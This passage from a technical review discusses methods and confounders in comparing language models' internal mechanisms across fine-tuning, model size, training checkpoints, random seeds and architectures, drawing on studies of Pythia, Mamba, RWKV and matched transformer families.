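Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following. The weights that recovered the internal state were mainly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly collected and passed on what the early layers had produced. With activation patching alone, the researchers could easily have attributed the internal state to the middle layers.

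The same test would be worth running on Goat. Copying the outputs of Goat's Value Fetcher heads into LLaMA raises accuracy from 66% to 82%. If copying the heads' weights instead left accuracy at 66%, the improvement would have to come from earlier components. A partial gain would be harder to interpret, because changes in several components may work only together.

### A visible difference that did not transfer

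The month experiment shows how misleading a difference between two matched models can be. Training on the answers and training on the circles both sharpened Llama's number circles. Anyone comparing the model before and after training would probably have attributed the gain of more than 35 points to the sharper circles.

Todd and colleagues tested this by copying only the circles for the month and the gap from the trained versions into the original model at layer 18. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, about the same as when they copied a random set of directions. They then copied the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most. This raised accuracy to 65.5% with activations from the version trained on answers and to 68.9% with those from the version trained on circles.

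Those 16 directions seem to mainly carry the sum of the month number and the gap. When Todd and colleagues replaced the copied values with their average over all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 62.9% and 60.5% for the two versions. When they averaged over questions with the same gap instead, accuracy was only 38.5% and 22.2%.

Sharper circles may still have mattered earlier in the computation. The new weights were in layer 3 of the version trained on answers and in layer 4 of the version trained on circles, so both versions could have used clearer operands to calculate the sum before layer 18. Copying the operands in at layer 18 may therefore have been too late. Repeating the patch at each layer from 5 to 17 would help to show whether the circles contributed earlier or not at all.

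### Strengthening or rewiring

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* argues that this may hold only for tasks the base model can already do. The paper therefore examines five kinds of mathematical problem that pretrained models initially do poorly on, including addition, number sequences and least common multiples.

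The main experiments follow Pythia-1.4B through fine-tuning and extract a circuit at each checkpoint by keeping the highest-scoring 5% of connections. Most of the components stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did, relative to the initial number of each. The study interprets this as the formation of a new circuit.

However, comparing components with connections favours that result, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does. Connections will therefore nearly always appear less stable. Some will also cross the 5% threshold because of small changes in their scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches in an unchanged model can return different connections that work equally well. The difference between two such searches would be the right baseline. Running the original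 circuit in the fine-tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did, would test more directly whether that circuit still performs the task.

### Format and confidence

Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy by teaching a model what kind of answer to give. Loos and Eberle (2026) provide evidence in *KV-Cache Patching* that this changes a model's internals differently than learning a skill does. They fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then swapped the key-value caches of the tuned and original versions. The cache holds the vectors through which earlier tokens influence later ones. Replacing it changes how the model has processed the prompt but not its weights.

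Conventions such as answering in German mostly transferred to the original model with the cache, and dispositions such as flattery transferred to a substantial degree. Skills such as extracting structured records from text mostly did not transfer. Loos and Eberle suggest that when a behaviour transfers, fine-tuning may have activated something the original model could already do. If so, a gain that transfers with the cache is weak evidence that the original model lacked the mechanism.

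Researchers can check for a format problem by counting how often the model gives the right type of answer. In the month experiment, the original model's top prediction was a month for 99.3% of questions, so the large gain cannot come from learning to name a month. For Pythia's three-operand questions, Stolfo and colleagues put two solved examples in each prompt, which should have reduced the problem. A stronger control would be to fine-tune a second copy on the same questions with shuffled answers. That copy would learn the format and the usual range of answers, but no arithmetic. If the late MLPs' share of the effect rose just as much, the increase would be weak evidence about calculation.

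Fine-tuning may also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 point higher than the only other likely answer before fine-tuning and 2 points higher afterwards. The model gives the same answer both times, but the probability of that answer rises from 73% to 88%. Patching effects measured in score differences would also double, even if every component had the same relative importance as before. Counting how often a patch changes the answer would avoid this problem.

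The same concern applies to swapping activations between a base model and a version trained on human preferences. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this one layer at a time and measures the change in the log-probability gap between a preferred and a rejected response. A larger change may reflect greater confidence as well as a stronger preference.

### What fine-tuning leaves unexplained

Comparing LLaMA with Goat can explain at most the 16-point difference in their accuracy on entity tracking. LLaMA already scored 66%, compared with 14% for guessing, and both models inherited that ability from the same pretraining. The comparison cannot show which texts produced the circuit, when it formed, or why another pretrained model might lack it. These questions matter most for pairs such as GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL, whose abilities come from pretraining.

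The multiplication models avoid this problem because Bai and colleagues trained them from scratch and could follow each digit from the start. But these networks are tiny and learned a single task, and a large model may not learn arithmetic from ordinary text in the same way. To find out how a pretrained model acquired a mechanism, researchers need checkpoints from its pretraining, or several models whose pretraining differed in a known way.

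## Separating size, training and architecture with families of models

A model family is a series of models that one developer trains with the same recipe at several sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes how EleutherAI built Pythia, a family that interpretability researchers often use. The original suite has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Every run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens, and produced 154 checkpoints. The text came in the same order at every size, so at step 8,000 a small and a large Pythia model have been trained on the same text.

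Researchers can study the effect of size by comparing the final checkpoints of such a family, which were all trained on the same data. They can study the effect of training time by comparing checkpoints from one run, as Nikankin and colleagues did with the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B. They can also compare checkpoints of different sizes that have the same accuracy or loss. Even within a family, though, depth, width and the number of heads all change together. Pythia-160M has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, while Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

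### What matching on accuracy unmatches

If two models are equally accurate, a gap in proficiency can't explain an internal difference between them. But matching models on accuracy creates other differences. In this example, the sizes and token counts are Pythia's, but the accuracies are invented.

| Model | Parameters | Training step | Tokens seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, final | 410 million | 143,000 | 300 billion | 60% |
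| Large, early | 2.8 billion | 8,000 | 17 billion | 60% |
| Large, final | 2.8 billion | 143,000 | 300 billion | 85% |

The large early checkpoint has nearly seven times as many parameters as the small final one but was trained on an eighteenth as much text. If more parameters and more text both raise accuracy, a large model can score as low as a small one only when it has been trained on less text.

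Suppose each doubling of the parameters adds 9 points and each doubling of the text adds 6. The large early checkpoint is 2.8 doublings ahead in size and 4.2 behind in text, so it gains about 25 points from size and loses about 25 from text. A mechanism M that depends on size and text in the same 9-to-6 ratio would be equally strong in both models. M would be weaker in the large checkpoint if it depended only on text, and stronger if it depended only on size. A difference in M therefore shows that M doesn't depend only on accuracy, but it doesn't show whether size or training is responsible. The model in the third row separates the two, because it has the same size as one model and the same training as the other, but its accuracy differs from both.

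An early checkpoint also differs from a model whose full training run was 17 billion tokens. Pythia's learning rate falls gradually over the whole run, so at step 8,000 it is still near its peak and the weights are changing quickly.

Two checkpoints from the same training run can even have the same accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps in four of the five model sizes they studied, with the largest drop in the smallest model. Checkpoints with equal scores on either side of such a drop might have quite different internals.

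Matching models on accuracy is still useful for measures such as faithfulness and relative patching effects, which become unreliable when one model fails the task.

Matching on loss creates the same imbalance between size and text, and it controls any single skill poorly because loss is an average over all tokens. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, giving those answers 20 times as much probability lowers the average loss by only 0.003. Two models whose losses agree to two decimal places can therefore differ greatly at arithmetic.

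### Random seeds as a baseline

Training the same design on the same corpus with different seeds produces different models, and the spread among them shows how much a measurement varies by chance. If the measurement is roughly normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2·σ. Two models then have to differ by about 2.8σ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a circuit whose size has a standard deviation of 5 heads across seeds, that is a difference of 14 heads.

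Van der Wal and colleagues made this baseline available for small models by training nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott's study of 1-back heads used four of these sizes. A new seed changes both the starting weights and how the software packs documents into training sequences, so differences between these runs reflect the combined effect of both.

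Most seeds had nearly the same average accuracy but often answered individual questions differently. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice science questions settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models choose each of four options equally often, two runs with a κ of 0.5 give the same answer 62.5% of the time. A study that keeps only the questions each model answers correctly would therefore analyse noticeably different questions even for two seeds of one design.

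Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. A researcher with one run per size could easily have ended up with one of them and attributed its unusual accuracy to its size.

Seeds also change circuits even when accuracy barely changes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that share one training recipe and differ from each other only in seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate at indirect-object identification. The study tested all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential attention heads and found that GPT-2 small needed three heads for the task, while each of the others needed two. With the study's threshold set at 0.95, however, the models that differ only in seed needed two or three, and in one of them the number went from two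 to three and back during the second half of training. So one extra head in a strong model would not be evidence about why it is strong.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares heads across seeds using their attention scores. These scores relate tokens to other tokens, so they mean the same thing in every run, unlike the coordinates of a head's output.

Repeated searches in one model can also return different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a similar result by Méloux and colleagues for EAP-IG, a widely used search method. A full baseline therefore needs repeated searches within one model as well as searches across seeds.

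The largest Pythia model trained with multiple seeds has 410 million parameters. Ten Llama-2-7B models have been trained with different seeds, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, the developers have not released them. For most of the models that interpretability researchers compare, the variation between seeds is unknown.

### Circuits across sizes and checkpoints

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues used the Pythia family to find out whether circuits stay the same as models grow and train. They chose four simple tasks: indirect-object identification, picking "he" or "she" to refer to a name, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They tracked accuracy in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they ranked the connections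 with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The relevant attention heads formed at similar points in training at every model size that learned the tasks. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, formed after about 2 billion tokens in most models. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain point, more parameters did not speed up learning. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect-object identification fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models had learning curves more like that of Pythia-160M.

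Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took over that role. To see whether the procedure had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from that name, and a last group promotes the remaining name. At each later checkpoint, the researchers disabled the heads expected to perform a step and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have performed it. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% at the last step. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the circuit in Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the others had.

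Comparing a checkpoint from before the 30-billion-token mark with one from after it would thus have revealed a head that only one of them used, even though both followed the same procedure. Comparing individual heads between a strong and a weak model could also reveal differences when the two models follow the same procedure.

Larger models had larger circuits, even though all but the smallest ended up performing about equally well on these tasks. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.90 for the dates task, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.60 for pronouns. Pythia has six sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the dates correlation is significant on its own. Larger models also have more components overall (Pythia-160M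 has 144 attention heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384), so a circuit can gain heads and still become a smaller share of the model.

The Pythia family is less informative about models that fail at a task. Pythia-70M never learned indirect-object identification, so Tigges and colleagues left it out of their analysis of the procedure models use for that task. They also warn that circuits found in early checkpoints that perform poorly are generally not meaningful. A single family cannot show whether other architectures behave the same way, and harder tasks may allow a greater variety of procedures.

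### Different architectures on the same text

Researchers usually have to train new models to vary architecture while keeping the data fixed. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 models, six each of the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Pythia is a transformer and can attend to any earlier token in its window. Mamba and RWKV compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, which they update with each new token. For each of six seeds, one model of each architecture was trained on the same sequences at the same steps, with the same tokenizer. The Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models had 160, 130 and 169 million parameters respectively, so they were also similar in size.

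Michaelov and colleagues saved 73 checkpoints per run. With the existing Pythia models and a set of GPT-2 replications, they had 1,418 model instances.

All of their results are behavioural. They recorded the probability that each instance assigned to words in ordinary sentences and compared it with three simple predictors: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. These predictors explained up to 98% of the variation. In all three designs, the probabilities first followed word frequency, then longer and longer word sequences. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, across designs as well as seeds.

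Models that make similar predictions can still differ internally. Other researchers have found circuits in transformers that predict a word from the one before it. Michaelov and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether such circuits also persist in Mamba and RWKV. The 18 models would suit this search well, because researchers could check any internal difference between architectures in six matched sets.

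The one serious limitation of these models is that each was trained on only about 2 billion tokens, which is roughly when induction heads first form in Pythia. Differences between designs that depend on later learning would not show up.

### Stricter controls on 64 larger models

Such differences do appear with more training. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all on 1 trillion tokens. Some were Llama-style transformers, and the rest were "linear" models (Mamba2, GLA5 and GDN2), which have a fixed-size memory.

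Models of the same size had the same training text in the same order, and the same seed, tokenizer, number of layers, width, code and tests. The linear models also had the same amount of memory and divided their parameters between modules in the same way. The published designs differ in both, so comparing them directly would have confounded how a model updates its memory with how much memory it has.

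Using the same learning rate for every design could favour whichever design it happened to suit, so Allen-Zhu searched for good rates for each design and trained every configuration at its best two or three. These runs replaced repeated seeds, because a single 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. They show whether a result holds in a second run, but not how much it would vary between seeds.

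Even after matching, the linear models had longer context windows at the two smaller sizes, and took two to three times as many training steps with smaller batches. Allen-Zhu argues that this favoured them, so it cannot explain where they did worse. Matching also changed Mamba2, which normally has no MLPs. The matched version has MLPs and half the usual depth, so the results may not apply to ordinary Mamba2 models.

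The controls also exposed a confounder within the architectures themselves. GDN2 compares new information with what its memory already holds and writes only a correction, while GLA5 adds the new information directly. GDN2 scored up to 1.1 points higher on an average of 13 benchmarks, but much of that lead probably came from mixing neighbouring tokens, which its more elaborate rule does as a side effect. When Allen-Zhu gave both designs "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, the lead shrank to at most 0.3 points.

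The same models show how badly matching on loss or benchmarks can fail. At 8 billion parameters and with Canon layers, the transformer and GDN2 had almost equal perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text, at 9.19 and 9.20. GDN2 scored slightly higher on the benchmarks, with 68.2 against 67.7. Each figure is the best across learning rates, so a design's perplexity and benchmark score may come from different runs.

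Allen-Zhu then tested retrieval by giving models five sentences, each stating a person's birth year, followed by a question about one of those people. Every model got at least 99% right. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences, both 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%, but the best linear model of that size fell to 68.2%. A researcher who used matching loss to hold general capability constant between a transformer and a linear model would have missed this gap of nearly 30 points.

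A harder question didn't help distinguish the designs. It gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were born in the same years as the first three, and asked about one of the others. Nearly every model scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Two models that score at chance haven't learned the skill, so their equal scores don't show that their designs are equally good.

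### Retrieval in released models

Downloadable models show a similar gap. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. In one test, the models were given a 1,900-token text with 16 facts early in it and had to recall one of them. At about 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy was 0.345 for Pythia, 0.05 for Mamba and 0.00 for RWKV.

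Before running the test, Chen and colleagues had decided that Pythia should lead both of the others by at least 30 points. On 200 questions it led Mamba by 29.5. When they repeated the test with 1,000 questions, the lead was 32.0 points, give or take 3.3, so the true lead could still be slightly under 30. The lead fell with more facts, to 26.0 points for 32 facts and 18.7 for 64. But Pythia came first, Mamba second and RWKV last in all ten comparisons at matched size.

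The pattern of errors suggests that Mamba's limited memory is the cause. Mamba-1.4B retrieved 6.5% of facts from early in the text and 32.6% of those near the question, while Pythia-2.8B retrieved about 45% regardless of position. A model that has to compress the whole text into a fixed-size state would lose early facts first, whereas a poor training recipe would more likely lower accuracy at every position.

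Released models also differ in how their developers trained them, so Chen and colleagues base their causal claim on tiny models they trained themselves, with about a million parameters or fewer, on a similar retrieval task. A recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of answers wrong when the text contained 128 facts. The error rate fell to almost zero after they added one attention layer that could reach the whole text and trained the model for long enough. With an added layer that could reach only nearby tokens, the error rate was 99.5%, so an extra layer alone was not enough. The layer that worked also gave the model more memory, which it needs according to the hypothesis.

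The study also tested whether models with similar representations have similar abilities. Chen and colleagues took 74 pairs of released models from different families, measured how similar each pair's representations were by mutual nearest neighbours, and compared this with the gap in the pair's retrieval accuracy. The correlation was +0.48, so more similar pairs tended to have larger gaps.

Size accounts for some of this, because small models resemble each other less and nearly all fail at retrieval, which keeps the gaps between them small. After Chen and colleagues controlled for size, the correlation was +0.30. They also caution that taking the best score over all pairs of layers, as they did, favours deep models. Still, these results don't support using a high similarity score as a sign that two models can do the same things.

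### Two comparisons with fewer controls

Other comparisons use unrelated models and attribute the differences between them to a single factor. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) attributes them to the design of the attention module. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, compares GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B and presents the comparison as one of size. The table lists both alongside the studies above.

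| Comparison | Training text | Tokenizer | Size | Repeated runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Same | Same | Varied on purpose | None | Circuits |
| Michaelov and colleagues, 18 new models | Same, in the same order | Same | Nearly equal | Six seeds | Word probabilities |
| Allen-Zhu | Same, in the same order | Same | Equal within each group | Two or three learning rates | Benchmarks and retrieval |
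| Chen and colleagues, released models | Same corpus | Same | Roughly equal | None | Retrieval and similarity |
| Venkatesh | Different | Different | Roughly equal | None | Heads whose removal breaks a task |
| GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B | Different | Different | 124 million and 9 billion | None | Features from sparse autoencoders |

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where it attends and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share one set. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another and counted how many it took to remove 80% of a model's performance.

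| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated sequences | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that all three models of the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped attention concentrates circuits in very few heads, but concedes that the model families also differ in tokenizer, training data and training recipe, any of which could contribute to the concentration.

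The counts may also be in different units. If each removal in Qwen2.5 takes out a set of values that several heads share, it affects all of those heads. Six removals in the 7-billion-parameter model could then affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head is in the first layer for both names and facts. Disabling a head there may disrupt everything the later layers do, much as deleting the input vectors would. The control experiments disabled heads in other layers, so they don't rule this out. A better check would test whether the model can still predict ordinary text without that head.

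The prompts also differed. Pythia completed sentences about facts, while Qwen2.5 answered questions, and each family had its own list of facts. The choice of facts alone made a large difference. Pythia-6.9B tolerated the removal of only 4 heads when tested on the 357 facts it got right, but 93 heads when tested on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models got right. Much of the contrast between the families could therefore come from their different lists.

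Venkatesh suggests training matched models with and without grouped attention. Training six seeds of each kind, at the size Michaelov and colleagues used, would be a manageable start.

The comparison of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B involves more differences. It relies on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. About 1% of the features were active on a given text in GPT-2, against 7% to 38% in Gemma, and the post describes Gemma's representation as denser. But the number of active features also depends on the autoencoder's training, and each model had its own autoencoder. The difference in density may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than from size or any other difference between the models.

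The post also tests whether a feature's activation predicts correct answers to maths problems. It did in 9 of 12 conditions for Gemma but only 2 of 12 for GPT-2. The post attributes this to a floor effect, since GPT-2 had solved none of the problems in an earlier test, and a model that nearly always fails leaves hardly any variation to predict. The similarities between the two models are more informative because they hold despite all these differences. Both models group texts by topic more than by form, and the kinds of text rank similarly in both by how many features they activate (a rank correlation of 0.87).

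To isolate the effect of size, a researcher could repeat the analysis on several Pythia models, training the autoencoders with the same settings and choosing a task that even the smallest model sometimes gets right.

### Regression over many models

With enough models, a researcher can adjust for several factors at once instead of matching on them. A simple version is

*Y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*M*ᵢ + β₂ log *N*ᵢ + β₃ log *D*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ + εᵢ

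where *Y*ᵢ is the accuracy of model *i*, *M*ᵢ the strength of the mechanism, *N*ᵢ the number of parameters and *D*ᵢ the number of tokens seen. *F*ᵢ is a constant for the model's family, and εᵢ is whatever remains. β₁ estimates how accuracy changes with M among models of the same family, size and amount of training. The family constant absorbs everything the family's members share, such as the corpus, tokenizer and design of the layers.

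Loss and average benchmark scores don't belong in this equation if M could affect them, because they might then be mediators, and adjusting for them might remove part of M's effect. But omitting them could leave the comparison confounded by general capability.

Including both size and capability in a regression rarely solves this, because the two rise together within a family. If two covariates have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their estimated effects is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That factor is about 10 at *r* = 0.95 and 50 at *r* = 0.99, and reaching the same precision as with uncorrelated covariates takes roughly that many times more models. Adding early checkpoints of large models weakens the correlation but introduces differences in training time. Under a single training recipe, size and the amount of text nearly determine the loss, so adding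 loss to a regression that already includes both captures little beyond small differences between runs.

Models from the same lineage also aren't independent observations. Vicuna, Goat and FLoat inherited their entity-tracking circuit from LLaMA, so finding it in all four models doesn't count as four discoveries. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia have different names but share a training corpus and most of their architecture.

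Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) rejects, on statistical grounds, treating such languages as independent, and uses their family trees to correct for their relatedness. *Computational Typology* (2025) separates correlations between families from correlations within them. In its example, two grammatical features were clearly correlated across language families. Within families, the estimated correlation was 0.50, but the plausible range of −0.67 to 0.98 was too wide to show whether the features were related. A regression over language models could likewise find a correlation between M and accuracy because both are high in recent families and low in older ones, even if they aren't linked within any family.

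A standard formula shows how much information related models provide about differences between families. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and the correlation within a family is ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent models. Thirty models in three families of ten, with ρ = 0.8, are worth fewer than four. Checkpoints can be even more alike. The 18 runs by Michaelov and colleagues produced 1,314 checkpoints, which at ρ = 0.9 would be worth about 20 independent models.

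Pairs of models raise a similar difficulty. The 74 pairs that Chen and colleagues analysed divide into 30, 24 and 20 for the three combinations of families, as families of 6, 5 and 4 models would give. If so, the pairs come from only 15 models, each appearing in 9 to 11 of them. The reported *p*-value of 0.009 for the correlation after controlling for size is too low if it treats the pairs as independent. Resampling whole models instead of pairs would give a fairer value.

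Training many small models from scratch avoids most of these problems. *Position* describes a project that trained hundreds of them and correlated their attention patterns with their behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of data. If such models differ only in seed, size, corpus and tokenizer can't explain a correlation between M and accuracy, but the seed could still affect both through some other feature. Angelica Chen and colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment that *Position* also describes. They noticed that syntactic structure appears suddenly inside language models during training, and that a jump in grammatical ability follows. They then changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the jump.
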